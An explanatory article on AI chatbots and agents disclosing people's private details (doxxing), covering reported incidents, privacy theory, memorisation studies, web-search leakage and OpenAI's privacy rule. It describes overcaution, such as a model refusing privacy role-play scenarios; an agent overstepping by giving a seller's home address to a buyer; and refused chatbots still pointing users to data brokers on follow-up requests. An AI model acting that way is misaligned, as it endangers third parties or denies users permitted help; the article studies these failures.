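# Doxxing by AI chatbots, and why training models to refuse personal-information requests falls short

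## What it means for a chatbot to dox someone

Doxxing is revealing a person's private or identifying details, such as a home address, without that person's consent. People have doxxed one another online since the 1990s, and AI chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language, now do it too. Most developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for such details, but the chatbots still reveal them. Harrison Dupré found in December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok was revealing home addresses (*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). Chatbots have also revealed phone numbers, legal names and birthdates.

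The word comes from hacker slang. Outlaw hackers prized anonymity, so one form of revenge was "dropping dox" (short for documents), which meant uncovering a rival's real identity and posting the proof. In *Doxing*, the philosopher Douglas (2016) defines the practice as intentionally and publicly releasing someone else's personal information onto the internet, often to humiliate, threaten, intimidate or punish them. The details need not be secret, and many are already public but hard to get at or scattered over many places.

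Douglas sorts doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymising doxxing takes away anonymity, for instance by linking a pseudonym to a legal name. Targeting doxxing takes away obscurity by revealing where to find someone in person. Delegitimising doxxing attacks credibility, usually with intimate or embarrassing material. *Doxxing*, a review of the research literature, rates this typology as the most sophisticated in the field. A chatbot that gives out home addresses is doing targeting doxxing, but chatbots also deanonymise people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly gave a performer's legal name and birthdate to people who had asked for neither.

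### What changes when a model does it

Under a literal reading of Douglas's definition, a chatbot hardly ever doxxes anyone, because nobody intends the release and an answer in a private chat is not a publication. The broader definition, revealing personal information without consent, requires neither intent nor publication. A good reason to prefer it here is that the exposed person loses the same obscurity whatever anyone intended. But it applies the same word to a program's mistake and a stalker's deliberate act. Douglas's verdicts on when doxxing is wrong also depend heavily on motive, so they do not carry over without more argument.

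A chatbot can dox someone without anyone involved meaning harm. In September 2026, a man let Muse, an AI agent from Meta (a program that acts for its user as well as answering questions), handle his listings on an online marketplace for a day. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse gave a buyer the man's home address without permission and told the buyer that the seller was home. The buyer drove half an hour, found nobody there and left angry. The seller learned about it from Muse late that night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) treats the case as a question of how much access such agents should have.

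In the other case, a Spanish engineer received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from strangers who thought they had reached a pharmacy, a clinic or a bicycle shop. La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre* reports that, where he could check, they had mostly got his number from Google's Gemini, and once from ChatGPT. The callers wanted a refund or a quotation. One sent him her name, photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment, so the wrong number exposed her as well as him. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), drawing on reporting by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a software developer in Israel who had the same problem.

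The engineer found out only because an annoyed customer sent him a screenshot. Cases like his come to light when somebody calls or turns up. If a stranger only reads an address in a chat window and keeps it, the person who lives there has nothing to notice. Victims can find a forum post, report it and ask for its removal, but they can't do this with a chatbot's answer, and the next user may get the same one. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots dox people.

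### Details that add up

Personal information is any detail tied to an identifiable person, from a phone number to the name of a child. Much of it isn't secret. A phone number counts as personal data under the European Union's data protection law, even though its owner regularly gives it to other people.

Much of this information is for sale from data brokers, businesses that compile records about individuals and sell or publish them. The brokers that matter most for doxxing run people-search sites. According to *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman's (2026) analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, these brokers copy and digitise public records, link them to a named person and offer the result online, often for a few dollars or even cents, and rarely with any serious check on the buyer.

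Most of what they sell comes from aggregation, which combines scattered details about a person into a profile that reveals more than each detail alone. Suppose a veterinary clinic lists an employee named Nora Tellwright on its staff page. A local newspaper once quoted her about flooding on Tansy Lane, where she lives, and a wedding notice names her sister, Hanna Orrow. None of these details would trouble anyone on its own, because the clinic is open to the public, Tansy Lane has sixty houses, and most people have relatives.

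Now put the three together. The employer shows which of several Nora Tellwrights this is. The street cuts the search from a whole town to sixty doors. Nora rents, so no deed bears her name, but the property register has one house on Tansy Lane under Hanna Orrow. That is very probably Nora's front door, and the clinic's opening hours suggest when she walks out of it. (If the guess is wrong, it is somebody else's front door, which is no comfort to whoever lives there.)

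When a person does this, Douglas calls it building a dossier, and remarks that the internet opened it to almost anyone with the desire and the time. A chatbot that can search the web removes most of the time required. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists aggregation as a risk distinct from exposure, and Nora's case shows the difference, because no single source exposed her.

### Why "public or secret" is too coarse

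Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, gives the best-developed reply to the defense that Nora had no privacy left to lose because every fact about her was already public. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. For example, patients tell doctors about symptoms, and doctors may tell a specialist but not an employer. On this view, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, and privacy is not the same as secrecy or personal control.

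In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) requires five details to determine whether a flow of information violates privacy: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. She calls these terms the "transmission principle"; examples are consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale. A description that omits any of the five is ambiguous. Here is the property register beside a chatbot's answer about Nora.

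| | Property register | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hanna, as an owner | Nora, as a resident |
| Sender | A records office | A chatbot |
| Recipient | Someone who came to the office | Anyone who types Nora's name |
| Type of information | Who owns a building | Where a person lives |
| Transmission principle | The law keeps ownership open to inspection | None, beyond asking |

All five have changed, although every piece of information was "public". Sherman makes the same point about paper records. To get one from a filing cabinet, a person must know roughly where someone lives, visit a government building, complete the required steps and perhaps wait, whereas a data broker's customer needs only a name. Nissenbaum uses the example of a shopping trolley. Ten people each glimpsing its contents on a different day is not the same as one party recording them on all ten days.

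The Muse case also shows that secrecy is the wrong test. Sellers often give buyers their addresses, because buyers need them to collect what they bought. The subject, the recipient and the type of information were all appropriate, but the disclosure was still doxxing because the seller had not consented to it.

Even a critical essay, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, ranks Nissenbaum's theory as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. But the theory relies on norms, which change over time. Telephone directories once printed names, numbers and street addresses for whole cities, whereas Gizmodo now counts a person's address or phone number among the most intimate things anyone can know about them. *Say Something Else* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that people also often disagree about what counts as a privacy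 violation, and concludes that fixed filtering rules are not enough on their own.

Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt but does not treat them as final. She tests a new practice against the interests of the people it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The last test is the most useful for chatbots. Property registers are open so that people can establish who owns what, and telling a stranger where a tenant lives does not serve that purpose. A chatbot that passes on a clinic's number from its staff page does serve the page's purpose, which is to let clients reach the clinic.

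### The harms

The gravest harms of doxxing predate chatbots. Sherman writes that for decades abusive people have used people-search brokers to track down others and stalk, harass, assault and even murder them. The victims are predominantly women, and attackers have begun to use the same method against public servants. The harms Douglas describes range from unwanted deliveries and nuisance calls to "swatting", a hoax report of violence that sends armed police to the victim's home. In extreme cases, harassers have posed as the victim and invited strangers to attack her. Douglas accepts that unmasking a fraud can be justified, but he does not accept targeting doxxing, because it deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

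That evidence concerns brokers and human doxxers. The chatbot cases above had milder results: misdirected calls, a fruitless drive, and, in the performer's case, impersonation accounts that reportedly appeared after the disclosure. A chatbot's disclosure could still easily lead to more serious harm, since an attacker can use an address no matter who supplied it. It is harder to say how much danger a chatbot adds. Sherman grants that a violent person could find a broker through an ordinary search engine. A chatbot removes the effort of searching, but that effort probably stops only some people.

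Wrong answers also cause harm. An outdated address, or the address of someone with the same name, sends a person looking for the target to an uninvolved household, and if that person is angry, they may not believe whoever answers the door.

On another view, the harm is complete before anyone visits the address. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classes Grok's disclosures as realised harm, not merely a risk, because the breach of privacy has already happened. Nissenbaum's account supports this view, since the norm is broken once the address reaches someone who should not have it, whatever that person does next.

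### Refusal training and over-refusal

A language model, the kind of system inside a chatbot, is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each round of predictions, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model will continue almost any text, and a plausible continuation of a question about an address is an address. Developers then train the model further, and the part of this stage that teaches it to decline certain requests is called refusal training. People or other models write sample answers or score the model's own, and further adjustments make a refusal more likely when a request resembles the samples. Refusal training does not produce a list of forbidden facts, reliably erase what the model learned earlier, or change what a search tool retrieves from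 the web. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that training models to reason over Nissenbaum's norms reduces inappropriate disclosure but still leaves the decision to the model.

Over-refusal is the opposite error: declining a request that the rules allow, such as one for a mayor's office number. Developers' rules, including OpenAI's privacy rule, do not forbid every question about a person. A chatbot that withheld all phone numbers would have prevented the calls to the Spanish engineer, but it also couldn't give anyone a pharmacy's number. Both errors appear in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), which had language models play characters who held details such as home addresses and bank account numbers. Four models gave the details to the rightful recipient in every observed conversation with one, but they also gave them to the wrong person. A fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused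 to play the characters because it treated the scenarios as attempts to obtain personal information. There are remedies other than more refusal. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples, with rewards for respecting the norms of the situation, substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure and left the model as useful as before.

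### Three ways a safeguard can fail

Users can ask for the same personal detail in different ways. In January 2026, Sherman directly asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for a home address, and all four refused. Newer versions have since replaced the ones he tested. His request named nobody, so the models had no address to reveal, and their refusals show only that they reacted to that type of question. He then tried Gemini and ChatGPT with a secondary request, which is a follow-up that seeks the same protected detail or one close to it. Both described the kinds of places where addresses appear, including data brokers, and Gemini named specific sites.

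A chatbot can also reveal personal information that the user didn't ask for. *PrivAct* (2026) gives an example about a clergyman and his congregation, in which a model answering a general inquiry revealed one member's private situation. A model trained to refuse suspicious requests would have had no reason to refuse this one, because the inquiry was harmless.

The test can also miss the failure. An evaluator who sent only direct requests and counted the refusals would have given Gemini and ChatGPT perfect scores in Sherman's trial. The grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a test answer passed, can miss it too. If it checks only for Nora's house number, it will pass an answer that omits the number but mentions that her sister Hanna owns the house.

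## Where the personal details in an answer come from

An address can get into a chatbot's answer in three ways. The model may have memorised it from its training text, a search tool may have fetched a page containing it, or the model may have made it up or attached a real address to the wrong person. The answer looks much the same to the user in each case, but anyone who wants the address removed needs to know where it came from. Deleting a web page doesn't remove the address from a model already trained on that page, and if the model itself made up the link between the person and the address, there may be no page to delete.

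### Memorised text

Memorisation means that a model stores passages from its training data and can reproduce them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a model's contents as statistical associations between fragments of text. The model contains no list of addresses. By Staufer's definition, a model holds personal data when it links a person, a property and a value strongly enough for someone to recover the link by asking. For an invented man, Pell Varrow of Sorrel Street, the property might be his house number and the value 14.

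Training builds the link gradually. Suppose one web page gives Varrow's full address. When training reaches that page, the model wrongly predicts what follows his name and street, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "14" slightly more likely there. Training on billions of other passages, unrelated to Varrow, then changes the same numbers and usually erases this small effect. If a hundred pages repeat his address, training strengthens the link a hundred times, with less time in between for it to fade.

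Researchers have known since about 2021 that they can get language models to reproduce training text, including contact details, and they soon linked this to how often the text is repeated in the training data. *Merlin* (2026) summarises the main early results. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from ten copies to a hundred adds about as much as going from one to ten. In the same year, Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages from the training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

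On the real web, though, a sentence that appears often may also be simple, which makes it hard to tell whether the model remembered it for its frequency or its simplicity. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added biographies of made-up people to the training text, each with nine details such as a birthday, and randomly chose how many times each biography appeared, from zero to 256.

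In the easiest tests, the prompt gave most of the biography, and the model sometimes only had to pick the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus did this with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies of the biography. Accuracy was considerably lower when the prompt gave only a name. Models memorized less from the same number of copies in the larger corpus, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. They also memorized some kinds of detail better than others, so a model could retain one fact from a biography but not another.

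Wei and colleagues also trained some models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the larger model trained on reworded versions answered more accurately from a name alone than its counterpart trained on exact copies. Data brokers' people-search sites publish the same record many times in different layouts and wordings. If a developer's training data includes those sites, they probably supply the kind of repetition that lets a model answer from a name alone.

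The best recent measurement of how often models memorise real people's details gives low figures. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public web corpus, then tested three models trained on it. They gave each model the 100 tokens immediately before each detail in the training text. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

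Even these percentages overstate what the model had memorised. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained by dividing the length of the longest string the two shared by the length of the answer. This overlap averaged 0.85 for the phone numbers that the largest model got right and 0.18 for those it missed. Many prompts included a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the prompt gave a person's name or other details instead of the original passage, the same model produced 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers. About 80% of the correct email addresses were at Gmail, and most followed an ordinary pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, that anyone who knows the name could guess.

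These results are compatible with *Hubble*. Wei and colleagues controlled the number of copies, whereas Luo and colleagues used details however often they happened to appear, and most people's contact details probably appear on few pages. But the low percentages may not carry over to the leading chatbots. Luo and colleagues tested models of at most 13 billion parameters, before any refusal training. Commercial developers have increased both model size, which lets models memorise details from fewer copies, and corpus size, which dilutes each copy. (Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times *Hubble*'s larger corpus.) These studies don't show which effect is stronger in Gemini or ChatGPT.

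A detail that appeared online only once is less likely to leak, but it still can. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced passages that models had copied back to their training data. When the model Comma wrote without a prompt, 40% of the copied passages opened with a string that occurred at least 100 times in the data, but 18% opened with one that occurred exactly once. *Memory Dial* (2026) also found that frequent sequences were easier to memorise, but it did not rule out memorisation of sequences that appear once. Rarity can even help memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised, and a model reproduced an entire Japanese sequence, one of 260,000 training samples, from a single token. The paper did not test whether a rare surname has the same effect, but it would be unwise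 to assume that obscurity protects anyone.

### Getting details out of a model

The simplest remedy is to remove personal details before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and other private details in a text and replaces each with a placeholder. Older tools look for fixed formats, such as ten digits in a row. Privacy Filter also considers the surrounding words, so it can mask a private individual's number and leave a public one alone. On a standard benchmark, it found 98% of the private details, and 94% of what it marked was correct. After OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the second figure rose to 97%.

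A filter that misses 2% of personal details still leaves many in a corpus containing many millions, but memorisation depends on how many copies of the same detail survive. If Varrow's address appears a hundred times and the misses fall at random, about two copies get through, and two are much harder to memorise than a hundred. But the misses will not fall at random. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and that its performance may vary with language, script and naming conventions. If it misses an address in an unusual format once, it will probably miss it every time.

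OpenAI reports that the filter's F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, fell to 54% on one specialised kind of text and rose to 96% after further training on samples of that text. OpenAI says that it uses a version of the filter in its own privacy workflows, but does not say in its announcement whether these include preparing ChatGPT's training data. The filter also has to decide who counts as a private individual, a judgement that is no easier at this stage than it is later for a refusal-trained chatbot.

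Removing repeated text also helps, but only partly. *Merlin* cites research in which near-copies of a passage added about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies did, so a tool that deletes only exact copies would leave most of the memorisation caused by slightly different broker pages. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers tried another technique, Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns to predict a whole passage. A fixed calculation chooses which tokens to leave out, so identical copies of a passage lose the same ones. But if two versions differ by even one token, the calculation can choose differently for each, and the model then learns from one version the tokens that were left out of the other.

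Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Their 1-billion-parameter models no longer retained biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but retained those confined to the last quarter especially well. *Apertus* reports the opposite pattern among its most-memorised book passages, where those inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens were memorised more strongly than those inserted between 9 and 12 trillion. The two experiments differ in model size, length of training and the texts used, so one does not refute the other. Still, developers cannot rely on early placement alone to keep a model from retaining an address.

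Once a model has been trained, the remaining option short of retraining it from scratch is unlearning, which means adjusting the model so that it loses particular facts. Staufer points out that this first requires finding out which facts about the person the model has memorised. That is hard, because a model can hold text that a given set of questions fails to bring out. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the formal point that failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the training data lacked it. Checking that unlearning has worked is hard for the same reason. A model that stops giving Varrow's address in reply to a hundred test questions may still give it in reply to the next, especially if it learned the address from many differently worded pages. *Hubble*'s models could answer questions about the reworded biographies even when the questions took forms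 the models had never seen.

Luo and colleagues point out that some editing methods treat every correct email address as a leak and target it directly. If the model only guessed the address from the person's name, there is no memory of the address to remove, and the naming pattern is as easy to guess after the edit as before.

Legal requests to erase personal data face the same obstacles. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and some American states, including California, grant similar rights. A company can find a record in a database, delete it and show that it is gone. Removing an association from a model is harder because the company has to find it across billions of internal numbers, and there is no agreed way to show that it is gone. Refusal training is much easier, but it may leave the link between Varrow and number 14 in the model,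 where a request that the training did not anticipate could still expose it.

### Live web search

When a chatbot searches the web, memorisation hardly matters. The system turns the user's question into a search query, runs it through a search tool, and puts the text of the returned pages in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. A single page is enough to supply a personal detail, and it can be one published after the model was trained.

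Most privacy research has concentrated on memorisation, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Profiling for Pennies* that this neglects the larger change. They built an AI agent that starts with a few details, typically a name and an employer or university, and assembles a profile of the person from public traces. More than 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct. Each profile took under 10 minutes and cost less than $3, and the agent did better than human analysts. People-search brokers already sell the addresses they hold for that little, but the agent could also work out facts that no single page contained. The results are a limited guide to chatbots, because the agent was purpose-built and the researchers had in mind people with pages on academic sites, who leave more traces than most. Still, *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*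 (2025) found that ordinary models with web access could retrieve and profile social media users from a username or a profile link alone.

The clearest evidence that chatbots draw on data brokers comes from Harrison Dupré's investigation of Grok. According to Sherman, Grok was given the names of 33 people who were not public figures and returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four others. In the published screenshots, Grok attributed at least some of the home addresses to a data broker, so its search tool only had to find the broker's page.

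The source can also be a single old document. In May 2026, Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years before moving to Australia, with a warning that it could not verify whether the number was still current. Novak thinks the number came from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. ChatGPT also gave him his former address, which was in the same document. When he asked for a California number, it gave him the number of another Matt Novak, near Los Angeles.

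Novak describes ChatGPT as doing a search, and it is much more likely to have found an obscure PDF that way than to have memorised it. He had the number for so long, though, that it may have been on other pages too. People who request government records give their contact details so that the agency can reply. Ten years later, ChatGPT was giving Novak's to anyone who asked, along with an old address where someone else now lives.

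The other four chatbots withheld the phone number. Grok refused even when Novak claimed an emergency, and it was the only one to notice that he was asking about himself. Claude kept refusing after he said that he had once had the number and forgotten it. Perplexity gave his username on the messaging app Signal instead, and Gemini offered two email addresses that Novak publishes himself. He then gave the chatbots a number that he hands out freely and asked whose it was. Only Gemini identified him as the owner.

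Perplexity also displayed his email address as a blanked-out placeholder, which Novak took for censorship by the chatbot. Many websites show the same placeholder to automated visitors to hide email addresses from them, so the source website, rather than Perplexity, may have masked the address.

All five chatbots can search the web, so each could probably have found the same PDF. They differed in how they handled the request, which is good evidence that refusal training can affect the search route. But the test was very small, with one journalist asking about himself. Grok, which refused his request in May, had been giving out strangers' addresses in December. Either xAI had changed Grok in the meantime or its answers depended on who was asking, whom they asked about and how they worded the request, but the PDF remained online in either case.

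### Keeping addresses out of search

A developer can stop its search tool from returning data-broker sites. A model that never receives a page cannot leak it, however the user phrases the question, which is an advantage over refusal. Blocking these sites would have prevented at least some of Grok's answers. It would not have helped Novak, because the government document was not a broker's page, and it does not cover court files, property registers or old newsletters. The developer would also have to keep its list of brokers up to date, and a user could still go to a broker directly.

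In his proposals for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman asks AI companies not to give out home addresses, not to tell users how to find an address elsewhere, and to stop lobbying for companies' freedom to copy and digitise public records. He would prefer regulators to set guidelines, with industry practice as the second choice, and he wants researchers to test more chatbots, including those from Mistral and DeepSeek. He does not prescribe a technique, though excluding data brokers from search would be an obvious way to meet his first request.

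His second request is harder to meet, as his trial shows. Sherman rated ChatGPT's answer slightly better than Gemini's because it named no brokers, but when he asked ChatGPT for the leading brokers, it listed ten. A list of companies in an industry is ordinary information, and journalists and people trying to get their own records removed need it too. Refusing to provide it would inconvenience them and barely slow down a stalker.

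Only the lobbying proposal would reduce the supply of addresses, and Sherman does not expect AI companies to accept it. Their models depend on text collected from the web, and they defend their right to use whatever is publicly available. A law that stopped brokers from republishing public records might also restrict AI companies. He is more hopeful about the other two proposals, which would leave every broker's page online. He blames the brokers for those pages.

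People can also opt out by asking a broker to take down their record. That removes the page from future searches, but they have to find every broker that lists them, and a broker that copies the public records again may list them again. Opting out also does not affect a model that has already memorised the page. Deleting one's own posts is no more reliable. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms with built-in AI features and found that half explicitly let those features draw on what users had published. In the leaks the researchers examined, AI tools still produced profiles from deleted posts, sometimes with phone numbers. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to address them.

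The page often belongs to someone else, such as a university, employer or club. These organisations publish names and achievements for good reasons, and Chen and colleagues expect them to resist deleting material that contains nothing sensitive on its own. They suggest that publishers instead strip hidden data from files and make it harder to connect one page with another. For example, a club could report a race result without naming the runner's employer. This would do more against aggregation than any filter that looks for addresses, because it removes harmless details that an agent could combine to work out a harmful one. But it also requires work from publishers who have never had a complaint.

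### Invented and misplaced numbers

A language model writes a phone number the way it writes everything else, one fragment at a time, choosing a likely one at each step. If it has learned a pharmacy's number, the likely digits are the right ones. If it hasn't, some digits are still more likely than others, so it produces a number with the right prefix and length, which may belong to someone. In a country with 100 million possible mobile numbers, 40 million of them in use, an invented number that fits the format has a 40% chance of reaching a stranger.

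Eileen Guo's May 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* describes people who received many such calls, including the Israeli software developer whose number Gemini had been giving to people looking for customer service. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, notes that the article also covered student research on using chatbots to find personal information. According to Gizmodo's summary, the working assumption is that the phone numbers come from training data. These would then be cases of memorisation after all, with the number attached to the wrong name.

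The case of the Spanish engineer shows how hard it is to tell where a detail came from. The Spanish newspaper *El País*, whose report La Nación carried, asked two experts, who disagreed. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks that his number appears on the websites of real businesses and that the chatbots find it there while answering. The engineer has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business. José Hernández-Orallo, of the universities of Cambridge and Valencia's Polytechnic, thinks that the models invented it. The chatbots gave the number for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a car wash and a seller of mangoes, which does not look like the result of learning a single fact. Google also called it a hallucination, or false output that sounds plausible.

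A model can invent a number and still repeat it across answers. Hernández-Orallo compares the model to a person who has to give a first girlfriend's phone number, has forgotten it and isn't allowed to say so. If that person is asked a thousand times, some number will come up a dozen times. A Google search for the engineer's number finds nothing, which makes it more likely that the number was invented, but Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* cautions that this is not conclusive.

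The strongest evidence supporting Petrini is that ChatGPT gave the same number to a man looking for work as a cook. Two companies' models would be very unlikely to invent the same mobile number independently. They may share a source or have picked up the same bias from similar training text, but one answer from ChatGPT is limited evidence. Hernández-Orallo suggests asking 10,000 questions about a service and counting how often the number appears. Repeating the test with web search on and then off would help show whether the number came from a web page.

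Some wrong numbers come from scammers. Petrini mentions cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed fake customer-service numbers that they had planted on the web. In those cases, the search tool found a page and the model accurately repeated the number on it.

Refusal training cannot prevent any of this. The engineer's callers had asked for a shop's number, and a model cannot withhold a private number that it has misidentified as a company's helpline. Training can instead teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't have a number. Without such training, filtering the training data could backfire, because a model trained on fewer real phone numbers may invent more.

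Erasure requests are also awkward here. Petrini says that the engineer can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number, and that European data protection law gives the request weight. But if the models invented the number, neither company has a record to erase. They could still block it with an output check, which inspects the answer rather than the request before the user sees it. This works however the number got into the answer, but it only helps people who have found out that a chatbot is giving out their number. A more general check could compare every helpline number with the business's own website before showing it. That would catch most invented numbers, but it would miss a number that a defunct shop's website still lists years after the phone company reassigned it, which is what the engineer suspects happened to him.

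## Which requests a model is supposed to refuse

Before training a model to refuse requests for personal information, a developer has to decide which ones it should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a privacy rule that tries to make this distinction.

Under the October 2025 version of this rule, a model must refuse to give out private or sensitive details about a person, even if anyone could find them on the web. Whether a detail is private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should be able to provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, it should give a public official's office number but not their personal one, because people expect personal numbers to stay private. When it provides personal data, it should cite a source if possible.

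OpenAI ranks the instructions in its Model Spec by authority and puts the privacy rule at the highest level, called "root". Neither users nor businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. Much of the Spec has less authority. For instance, a model should normally avoid swearing, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts that restriction.

### The mayor, the estate agents and the employees

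In the rule's first worked example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model refuses on the grounds that public figures have privacy too. If the user then explains that they meant the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. It should also either offer the office details or ask what the user wants to contact her about, so that it can suggest an official channel. The difference is that her office publishes its number for residents to call.

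The second example concerns private individuals. A user asks for a list of estate agents who sell homes in Plano, Texas, and the model should provide names and contact details. Refusing to protect the agents' privacy is again a violation. Many estate agents are self-employed, and the number they advertise may well be their own mobile, but they want strangers to call it.

In the third, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI marks two answers as violations. One is a flat refusal, because the model could serve the user's legitimate aim in another way. The other is a plan for collecting employees' names from networking sites, working out their email addresses by trial and error, and finding their homes in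 the city's property records. Much of that plan relies on public sources, so the rule evidently covers compiling information as well as repeating details the model already has. The model is supposed to decline to share the sensitive details and suggest a better way to approach the company.

The Acme example is less clear than the other two. The model's refusal covers employees' phone numbers without distinguishing work numbers from personal ones, and it doesn't mention email addresses. By the reasoning in the mayor example, the model should give out the number of Acme's press officer, whose job is to take outside calls, but probably not the number of someone in accounts.

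A refusal appears among the wrong answers in all three examples. OpenAI labels these refusals conflicts with the "chain of command", the principle that a model follows its user's instructions unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. On this view, a model that withholds the mayor's office number out of caution has still disobeyed its user without good reason.

None of the three examples covers a user who simply asks where a named private person lives, which is the kind of request that led Grok to reveal so many addresses in December 2025. OpenAI probably considers that case too easy to need an example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company uses few examples and often chooses hard requests near the boundary between right and wrong answers.

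### Why a good reason doesn't help

OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as "restricted content" and allows no contextual exceptions for it, even though context helps decide whether a detail is private. These rules are consistent if context matters only in that decision, and no purpose justifies releasing a detail once it is judged private. OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate.

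A model also must not ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. (It may ask the Toronto user for their purpose because it has already refused to give the personal number.) Users can lie about their intentions. OpenAI makes this point about a separate ban on political persuasion tailored to a particular person. If a model made an exception for users who want to be persuaded themselves, OpenAI says, anyone could get around the ban by posing as the target. A stated purpose can never make a forbidden request allowed, but a model should refuse to help a user who mentions an illicit aim, even if it would have given anyone else the same information.

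The one exception is for material that the user supplies. In another example, a user uploads a school's alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Refusing to make the spreadsheet is a violation. OpenAI reasons that reformatting information the user already has adds little risk, and that plenty of other software could do the same. But the model must not fill in missing details, or fetch a restricted document because the user gave its title or a link.

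This exception is riskier than it looks, because a sortable list of phone numbers is more useful to a nuisance caller than a scanned booklet. A user could also upload the staff page, newspaper article and wedding notice that mention Nora Tellwright, the invented clinic employee, and ask what they reveal about her. The rule allows the model to summarise all three but forbids it from supplying missing details, such as her address. Yet once the model has put her street and her sister's name in one paragraph, the user needs little more to find the address.

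### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* deal mainly with teenage users and how models describe their own limits, and mention no change to the privacy rule. The revision of 29 October 2026 was larger. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and faithfulness to what people intend.

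In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI blogger thezvi compares the old and new versions and finds that OpenAI, when explaining what root-level rules are for, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. He considers this a change for the worse. It makes little difference for home addresses, since the main reason to keep them private is that someone might go there and hurt the resident.

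The revision also added guidance on what a model may do with things it knows about its own user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a pregnant user who wants to ask colleagues to change restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy, which she brought up in a different conversation. In another example, the model plans a birthday invitation around ramen and mini-golf for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, without mentioning his sobriety. Thezvi quotes a third example, in which a model ordering food finds an old email about the user's peanut allergy and should ask the user before telling the restaurant. OpenAI calls failing to ask a breach of contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's term.

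These examples fit the Muse case better than the older rule, which is about requests for information. Muse was acting for the seller when it told a buyer where the seller lived. But this guidance has only user-level authority, so users can override it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It says the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, and that training can also produce behaviour it never intended. ChatGPT probably broke the rule when it gave Novak his old phone number and address in May 2026, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted it to.

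### Anthropic, Google and xAI

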